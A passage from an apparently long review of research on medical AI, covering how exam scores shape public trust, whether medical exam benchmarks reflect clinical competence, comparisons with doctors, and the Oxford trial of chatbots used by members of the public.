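GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and lowest when it was largest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence.

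The numbers support the weaker conclusion that people would be about equally bad at anticipating the mistakes of a strong model and a weak one, not that they would suffer more mistakes with the strong one. GPT-4 came last only in the final column, where all eight models were within 0.013 of each other, and it still came first for a user who wanted to be 90% sure. With α at 99, right answers hardly count, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. On those questions, people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, roughly 61%. GPT-4 gets no credit in this column for making fewer mistakes in total.

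### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

People may also generalize more broadly about an AI than about a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the people in each subject.

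Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Other participants saw the true scores after every set, but even at the end they rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Participants also expected the AI's scores in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's. In reality, the scores were about as closely related for the AI as for people. When participants learned that one of the less accurate AIs had done worse than they thought, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, even though their first estimates for math and video games had been too low. They noticed some of its strengths and weaknesses, but not enough. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

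Vafa and colleagues found that participants rarely generalized from one random question to another. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding here, because a single answer is much weaker evidence than a score out of 12, and Vafa and colleagues didn't ask about people for comparison. An exam result is more like the scores in the trivia experiment because it summarizes hundreds of questions. If people believe that an AI that is good at one subject tends to be good at others, they may expect similar results well beyond the subjects on the exam.

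Some evidence suggests that people expect AI to share their preferences, as well as to find the same things difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

### Trust in health advice

People can believe that an AI is capable without being willing to follow its advice. Experiments on health advice have measured this willingness more directly, and their results seem to contradict one another.

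Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that people put a great deal of trust in medical answers written by AI. They collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website, along with the doctors' replies, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors checked GPT-3's answers and, by the study's criteria, 56% were of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy. Three experiments followed, each with 100 members of the public.

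In one of the experiments, participants tried to tell GPT-3's answers from the doctors' and did no better than if they had tossed a coin. In another, they rated answers without knowing the source:

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

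Participants rated the AI's accurate answers significantly higher than the doctors' for validity and trustworthiness. They rated its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors', so they evidently couldn't tell which advice was bad.

"Low accuracy" makes the answers sound worse than they were, because an answer could fall in that group even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The doctors were also not at their best. They were answering strangers online, and some of their replies had typing errors and unfinished sentences. GPT-3 is also much weaker than today's models, so people may now see fewer bad answers, though they may be no better at recognizing them.

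Reis, Reis and Kunde found that people trusted medical advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI. For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), they showed 2,280 people the same advice about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They varied only the label, which attributed the advice to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. ChatGPT had written all of the advice, and a doctor had edited it.

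If people thought an AI was involved in the advice, they rated it as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it, whether or not a doctor was also involved. The effects were small, at around 0.3 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group would give a higher reliability rating than a randomly chosen person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand or how many saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced it, which was about one in five in every group.

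People may think less of a doctor for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 1,276 adults, participants rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even when the doctor used it only for administration.

A more recent experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), tested whether people trust an AI more if it has a medical role. The 1,502 participants, all American adults, saw advice from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The advice concerned cholesterol, chest pain and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. For the first two topics, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The AI nurse's title and training gave it no advantage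 over a general chatbot.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Half the participants saw commonsense advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest pain. The others saw correct but surprising advice, such as treating the pain as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice as less credible, by 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest pain, whoever gave it. So people may lose trust in even a reliable system when it tells them something they didn't expect, which is when its advice is most useful to them.

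People who were skeptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. Landrum and colleagues see this as their most important finding, but the correlation was only 0.18, so skepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. They found no such link for ChatGPT.

### Why people trust AI both too much and too little

Much of the conflict comes from the fact that some researchers varied the text while others varied the label. A study from 2025 varied both. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants read health information by a language model or by human professionals, with a label that was sometimes false. Their average trust scores were:

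| | Labeled as human | Labeled as AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| Written by human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |

People liked the model's text more than the human text, but they liked the AI label less than the human one. The text had the larger effect, so they trusted correctly labeled AI text slightly more than correctly labeled human text. An experiment that hides the source will therefore show that people trust AI advice, while one that changes only the label will show that they distrust it.

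Distrust in these studies is also relative. Participants in Landrum and colleagues' study rated the nurse as more competent than either AI, but they still gave both AIs about 4.8 out of 7, above the middle of the scale. Someone who prefers a nurse may still follow a chatbot's advice when no nurse is available.

The kind of task probably matters too. Kelly and colleagues asked about trivia, where an answer is right or wrong and people expect a machine to do well. Patients also want a doctor to care about them and take their circumstances into account. An AI label may make them doubt that they'll get this, and passing an exam doesn't address that doubt.

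Projection can lead the same person to trust an AI system too much and then too little. After the system passes a hard exam, they expect it to do easy tasks well, so they don't check its work. When they then see it make a mistake that no competent person would make, they may stop using it even for work it does well.

### From exam headlines to trust

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public. Doctors and lawyers may interpret a score differently because they have taken the exams and know what they don't test. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the head of NCBE's assessment programs was disappointed that it hadn't got everything right. People would rarely react that way to a human candidate who passed.

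The closest experimental evidence on professionals comes from Shekar and colleagues, who also had doctors rate the answers from the health website. Six doctors who didn't know the sources rated GPT-3's answers about as highly as other doctors' answers. Three who did know rated GPT-3's answers much lower. This suggests that doctors share the public's bias against the AI label, but the groups were tiny and made up of different people, so the three may have been stricter raters. The doctors could also check these answers for themselves, whereas with an exam score they would have to judge a system by work they haven't seen.

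We know of no experiment in which people learn different exam scores for the same AI and then say how much they trust it. The closest is in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), where participants had an AI's help in spotting liars on a game show. Some of them learned how accurate the AI had been, for example that it was right in one set out of five. That accuracy was for the same task they were doing, whereas an exam score is for a different task, so readers have to decide how much they can infer from it about the task they care about.

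The link between exam headlines and trust is therefore an inference from these studies. The math and trivia experiments give good reason to think that passing an exam raises people's expectations of an AI, including for work the exam didn't test. It is less clear that higher expectations make people more willing to act on its advice. The AI nurse experiment is some evidence against this, since describing the AI as "trained on medical data" didn't increase people's trust, although that is a vaguer claim than "scored 100% on the medical licensing exam".

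Researchers could easily test this directly by showing all participants the same advice with the same AI label and varying only what they are told about the exam: nothing, a bare pass, or a score in the top 10%. They could then ask participants how well they expect the system to do on easy and hard parts of the job, and whether they would check its work.

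## Tests of whether medical exam scores reflect clinical competence

Critics of medical exam announcements often claim both that a model's exam score is weak evidence of how well it would do clinical work and that models are bad at clinical work. These claims need separate evidence, because a model could be a good diagnostician even if its exam score were a poor way to find that out. To test the first claim, researchers have to compare models' exam results with their results on clinical tasks. To test the second, they need to know how well doctors do on the same tasks, which several of the best-known studies didn't measure.

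### Which questions people and models find hard

Spanish graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy take national multiple-choice exams to enter specialist training. The exams rank candidates for a limited number of places, so they are not licensing exams. According to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*, 13,711 people sat the medical exam in January 2025 for 9,007 places.

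*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the four professions' January 2026 exams. It ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and used two prompts for every model, for a total of 12 configurations. The best configuration answered 795 of the 839 questions correctly (94.8%), including 202 of the 203 in medicine. The average candidate got 65% in medicine, 56% in nursing and 61% in pharmacy.

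The researchers then tested whether the questions that were hard for people were also hard for the models. They calculated each question's item facility, the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, separately for the candidates and the 12 configurations. For the 828 questions with complete data, the rank correlation between the two orders of difficulty was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). Neither measure covers clinical work, so the correlation can't be used to predict clinical performance from an exam score.

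A figure of 0.40 looks low, but the models' high scores would have reduced the correlation anyway. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly, so those questions can't be ranked by difficulty for the models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore worked out what to expect if the models were simply stronger candidates, for whom every question was easier by the same amount. In their simplest simulation, this means that

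model's odds of a right answer = k × candidates' odds,

with the same k for every question. Suppose k is 12. A question that 25% of candidates get right has odds of 1 to 3, which become 4 to 1 for the model, or 80%. A question that half of candidates get right becomes a 92% question, and a 90% question becomes a 99% one.

The researchers chose k to match the models' real average of 93% and simulated the exams 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no simulation gave one as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right, but the actual number was 147.

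This is reasonable evidence that the models were not just better versions of the human candidates. The size of the gap is less certain because the 12 configurations used only four models, and a model tends to give the same answer under a different prompt. If each test-taker has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, 12 independent test-takers would all get it right 7% of the time, but four would do so 41% of the time. If the simulation treated the configurations as independent, as its description suggests, it underestimated how many questions they would all get right. A fairer comparison would be with a few top candidates, but the researchers had only totals for the candidates, not each person's answers.

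The models' weaknesses were also fairly ordinary. On every question that at least 80% of candidates got right, at least half of the configurations were right too. When a configuration made a mistake, it chose the candidates' most common wrong answer 64% of the time, about as often as that answer's popularity would predict.

The study involved no patients, so it can't show whether the models are clinically competent. But it weakens the usual reason for inferring competence from a score, which is that people who have the tested knowledge tend to have the untested skills too. If models acquire even the tested knowledge in a different pattern from people, there is less reason to assume that they also have the untested skills.

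### Changing the questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested whether models could still answer MedQA exam questions after the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (points) |
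| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text and table assign the drops for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini differently. The figures above follow the text, which fits the drop of about 25% that Futurism reported for GPT-4o.

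Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on familiar patterns of answers. But the altered questions are also harder for a test-taker who reasons well, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option, not just finding the best one. No doctors or students took the altered test, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to AI.

The comparison between models is more useful because it doesn't need a human control. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got 63 of the 68 original questions right, but on the altered ones DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Claude got 40. The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones designed to reason at length before answering. Nearly all leading models now do this, so the large drops are probably no longer typical of them.

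Models can also get exam questions right without the information the questions are supposed to test. García-Hidalgo and colleagues withheld the images for some nursing and pharmacy questions, and the model configurations still answered 71% of those questions correctly. Some of the images may not have been necessary. Always picking the longest option would have scored 35% on the Spanish exams, compared with 25% for guessing, though the researchers found no clear sign that the models depended on such cues.

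In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, Gu, Naumann and colleagues (2025) stress-tested leading models for this kind of weakness, especially on questions that combine text and images, and found that simple changes often disrupted the models' performance. Topol (2026), one of the researchers, named GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models and said they were "not ready", citing faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and invented details. In a later rerun of the readiness test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79, compared with 69 for earlier models, so at least part of the weakness was specific to those models.

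### Reading clinical text

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and irrelevant details, unlike the tidy summaries in exam questions. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 87 tasks in nine languages, built from real clinical text, including health records, case reports and online consultations. The version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026 covers 95 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

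DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92 on a set of USMLE questions, but scored only 44.2 out of 100 on the BRIDGE benchmark. The highest BRIDGE score without worked examples was 44.8, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, presented the 92 and the 44.8 as if they were the same model's scores. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) then interpreted the 44.8 to mean that the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

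Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the overall score averages different measures for different kinds of task. The best results were 87.6 for judging whether one clinical statement follows from another, 70.9 for classifying texts, 34.7 for summaries and 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes. A summary with a low score isn't necessarily bad, because common automatic measures reward overlap with the wording of a reference summary.

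The models also did much better when the prompt included five worked examples. Of the 95 models, 91 improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five randomly chosen examples can't teach a model much medicine, but they can show it what kind of answer the graders want. The models therefore probably lost some points without the examples because the instructions were unfamiliar.

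BRIDGE also has no human score for comparison, and a doctor who had to assign codes from memory might do badly too. It is good evidence that an exam score of 92 doesn't carry over to other medical text tasks, but it doesn't show that models read records worse than doctors do.

The leaderboard for *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, had grown to 107 models by April 2026. The top average score without examples was still only 46.7, for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. That model scored 97 on a task using brain MRI reports and 0 on coding Spanish cancer records, so its average is a poor guide to its performance in any particular use. The few proprietary models named on the leaderboard are old, so its slow progress doesn't show that the leading models have stopped improving.

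### Following a case from the first complaint

The writer of an exam question has already decided which facts matter. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, instead gave models 29 published cases in stages. The models first had to list possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), then choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. The 21 models included GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

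Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had full information, but failed to give an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Marc Succi, who led the work, explained in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that the list matters because it determines which tests a doctor orders, and a list with the wrong possibilities could delay treatment for a stroke.

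The scoring exaggerates the gap between final diagnoses and lists of possible ones. The questions asked for all the answers that applied, and a model "failed" if it left out one correct answer or included one wrong one. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time would get the whole list right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). On the study's plain accuracy measure, this gap was about 21 percentage points, which is substantial but far smaller than the gap in the headline figures.

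Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, meant to penalize uneven performance. It plots a model's accuracy in five domains on a five-sided chart and measures the enclosed area as a share of the maximum. A model with the same accuracy in every domain gets that accuracy squared, so 90% becomes 0.81 and 81% becomes 0.66. The actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. PrIME-LLM spreads the models out more mainly because it roughly squares their accuracy, and it ranks them almost exactly as plain accuracy does (a correlation of 0.98).

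The study has other limits as a test of current models. The researchers switched off optional reasoning settings and web search, which a doctor using the systems could leave on. Medical students graded the answers, with one student per answer. No doctors took the test, and Rao and colleagues say it was not designed for comparisons with people. Succi thinks the models still can't reason from limited information as a doctor can, but the study didn't test how well doctors do this.

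Models have also had difficulty with limited information in other cases. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, the best models correctly diagnosed about 42% of 104 difficult cases using only the history and physical examination, and about 56% once they also had basic laboratory and imaging results. Doctors would presumably improve with more information too.

### Comparisons with doctors

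When researchers do include doctors, models often come out ahead. A study published in Science on 30 April 2026 tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. The magazine Reason gives the main results:

| Task | o1-preview | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis on a list, published cases | 78% | about 30% |
| Next steps in five cases, average score | 89% | 34% |
| Exact or very close diagnosis on arrival, real emergency cases | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

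The emergency cases are the most relevant to clinical work, because the information came from real patients. Two doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing whether a colleague or a model had made them.

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd objects that five of the study's six experiments compared the model with doctors' results from earlier studies. This objection doesn't apply to the emergency comparison. He also argues that the scoring rewarded long lists of possibilities, and that the model's advantage shrank as more information about the emergency patients came in. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the model, o1, still beat the doctors at every stage measured.

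In the Mass General Brigham study, models were weakest at the start of a case, whereas here o1 had its largest lead over doctors at that point. These results can both be true, because a model can do worse with little information and still outperform doctors, who also struggle then. The studies also scored answers differently. A longer list of diagnoses is more likely to include the right one, which helps if graders only look for that, but it is also more likely to include a wrong one, which Rao and colleagues counted as a failure. In practice, a doctor wants a list long enough to include the dangerous possibilities and short enough to act on, which neither scoring method measures directly.

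The emergency result is good evidence against the broad claim that models lack clinical competence, at least for diagnosis from written information. Leading models now score higher than most doctors on structured clinical evaluations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, although nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated cases. The models that scored above 99% on MedQA in September 2026 are newer than those in any of these studies and would probably do better.

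Even so, diagnosing from a chart is only part of the job. Someone had already examined the emergency patients and written down the findings. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* accepts that models rival doctors at diagnosis and argues that the remaining doubt is about safe reasoning with a patient who leaves things out, rather than about knowledge. (An Oxford trial with 1,298 members of the public tested what happens when people describe their own symptoms to a chatbot.)

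### Whether to retire exam benchmarks

In February 2025 Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued in the journal NEJM AI that the field should stop measuring medical AI by exams. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases and the knowledge of nurses and other staff, and can't test other tasks that hospitals want AI for, such as summarizing conversations or writing prescriptions. One review found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

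Raji worries mainly about how exam scores affect decisions. She told Science News that much of the optimism about these systems was "anchored to these medical exam test benchmarks" and was now leading people to use them on patients. She would rather base tests on clinical work, by interviewing staff, collecting the questions they really ask and studying how hospitals use the systems. However, she went too far in saying that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how real doctors perform, since doctors with higher USMLE scores have slightly lower patient death rates. The exams can still be a poor test of AI even if they are useful for assessing doctors.

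*MedHELM* (2025) is an attempt to replace medical exams with 121 tasks, ranging from note-writing to administration, that 29 clinicians helped define. Most of the nine models tested scored between 0.74 and 0.85 out of 1 for writing clinical notes, but only 0.53 to 0.63 for administrative work. A hospital can use such results, unlike a single exam score, to decide which jobs to give a model.

The best reply to the proposal is that any replacement is also a test, and someone has to check that it predicts clinical performance. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, including Raji, make this argument in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025). They would keep benchmarks, which are cheap and easy to repeat, but have each hospital check them against its own records. Hospitals could publish the results without sharing patient data.

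Researchers examined whether MedQA scores reflect clinical competence. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten real patients whose doctors had recorded the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the patient notes.

| Model | MedQA | All patient notes | Notes matched to questions it got right | Notes matched to questions it got wrong |
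| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compared the third and fourth columns of this table, saw little difference, and concluded that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict a right answer on a similar patient. But "all patient notes" already includes the notes for questions the model got right, so this comparison hides part of the effect. They don't report the last column, but it follows from the others if all the figures cover the same notes. For Biomerge, which got 57% of the MedQA questions right,

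0.36 = 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.43 × w, so w ≈ 0.19.

Biomerge was therefore right about 49% of the time on notes matched to questions it had answered correctly, and about 19% of the time on the others. Four of the seven models had a gap of at least 25 points. For those models, a correct exam answer was useful evidence that they could apply the same knowledge to a patient.

But an exam announcement gives only a total score, and the totals predicted almost nothing. The correlation between the first two columns of figures is about −0.06 across the seven models, and 0.18 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer to the patient notes. Seven models are far too few to estimate a correlation well, and all of them are long out of date. Exam claims still need this kind of evidence, and developers could collect it for current models.

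Other evidence suggests that exam totals carry some information about clinical competence. In the NYU Langone study, the general-purpose models outscored OpenEvidence on exam questions and on the other two tests, though doctors in the later survey favored OpenEvidence.

The exams have become too easy for the best models, and validation would not change that. On the Spanish medical exam, 10 of the 12 configurations scored between 95% and 99.5%. A hospital can still use such an exam to reject a weak model, but not to choose among the strong ones.

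## The Oxford trial of chatbots with 1,298 members of the public

In most tests of medical AI, someone with medical training has already written up the case, but people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to describe the case themselves and then decide what to do about the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run from the University of Oxford, that tested how well this works. On their own, the three language models in the trial named a relevant illness about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so about a third of the time, less often than people who looked for answers in their usual way.

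### How the trial worked

The researchers registered their plan in advance and collected the data between August and October 2024. They recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the groups to resemble the UK population. Each participant read up to two invented scenarios and responded as if they were at home with the symptoms described.

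Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a cold and hay fever to pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They included details that didn't matter, so that participants had to work out which ones did. For each scenario, participants answered two questions:

- What level of care do you need? The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. An answer was right if it matched the three doctors' unanimous choice.
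- Which medical conditions did you consider? An answer was right if at least one condition was on a list made by four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Meta's Llama 3 and one with Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any source, and most members used a search engine or the NHS website. Each group provided 600 answers.

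### What the models and the participants got right

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

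Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group, which implies that it named one in just under half of cases. The control group was also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The chatbots made no clear difference to the level of care people chose. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

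The drop from 95% to about a third probably exaggerates how much worse participants did than the models alone. An answer counted as right if it included one matching condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models probably gave longer lists, which would have given them more chances to be right. The question about care allowed only one answer, and on that question the models alone scored about 13 points higher than the participants.

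Some public statements about the trial went further than its results. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the work, said asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Individual conversations support this, but chatbot users chose the right level of care as often as the other participants. Bean and colleagues wrote in an online summary that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". This is true for naming conditions but not for choosing care.

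People who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answers got lost

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models mentioned one in conversation. So more than half of the total drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

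To see what went wrong in the conversations, Bean and colleagues read 30 of them. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. In one conversation they published about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

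The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were symptoms of the brain hemorrhage in their scenario. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue for doctors too, but the advice to rest was dangerous even without it, because the other symptoms also fit meningitis. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

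Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including one who, in a scenario about kidney stones, redirected Llama 3 after it initially misread the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

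### Comparison with exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers examined whether a cheaper test would have predicted these results, an analysis they added after registering their plan. They gave the three models the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios.

The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark. For each model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's score on the matching exam questions with the results of that model's users. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care, and it was largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

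The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gaps. Some topics had very few exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for brain hemorrhage), and a score based on six questions is too imprecise to correlate well with anything. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether models with higher overall exam scores help people more. But exam questions are still likely to miss the problem, because they supply all the relevant facts and grade the model's own choice, whereas in the trial a person had to supply the facts and make the choice.

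Simulated patients seem more promising because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right care 57% of the time, both higher rates than the real participants achieved.

The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when the simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing care, the real participants scored only about 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. Real people vary in what they notice, leave out and believe, but ten copies of GPT-4o given the same scenario behave much like one patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients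 all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care.

### Objections to the trial

All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. That doubt is well founded for naming conditions, because the models alone already did this 95% of the time and more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. There is less reason for doubt about choosing care, where the models alone were right only 56% of the time and had a lot of room to improve. Newer models may also ask better questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and human participants.

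The participants responded to invented scenarios rather than illnesses of their own. Bean and colleagues chose this design to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed in this one. Using invented scenarios could have made the results better or worse than they would be with real patients. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has more reason to mention it than someone earning £2.25 for a survey. But the participants had their symptoms written out in front of them, while real patients have to find the words themselves and may be frightened or in pain.

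A control group with web search is also hard to outperform, especially in a country where a search often leads to the NHS website. The trial therefore shows only that these three chatbots were no better than the alternatives people already had, not that chatbots are useless. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot. It would be harder to make today because many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, which was still uncommon when the trial took place.

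### Chatbots that interview the patient

Doctors ask about symptoms rather than relying on patients to know which ones matter. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same. In the study, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on the company's Gemini models. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis.

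The researchers counted the chatbot as right if its five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. The chatbot was not significantly more accurate when it used standard medical-history questions (78%) than when it chose its own (72%).

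In a blinded comparison of 517 cases, SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the clinicians couldn't ask the patients anything, and the diagnoses used to check the answers were self-reported.

Still, this is good evidence that a better interview can recover some of the information the Oxford participants left out. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to these omissions, but by the Oxford figures they explain less than half of the loss. Their study didn't measure whether people picked the right diagnosis from the list or went to the right place for care.

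Giving a model more medical information doesn't solve the problem either. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven general-purpose models and found that authoritative clinical information reduced their errors overall. But the models still made errors when they lacked information about the patient's current situation. When given the complete procedure for a patient to follow, six of the seven became more likely to move on to the next step too early.

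Google has also tried an interviewing chatbot in a working clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with a system called AMIE before an urgent care appointment. The diagnosis in their records eight weeks later was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one.

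The study had no comparison group, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. The patients' doctors also saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnoses they recorded. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each treatment plan found AMIE's plans as safe as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective.

### Independent tests of ChatGPT Health

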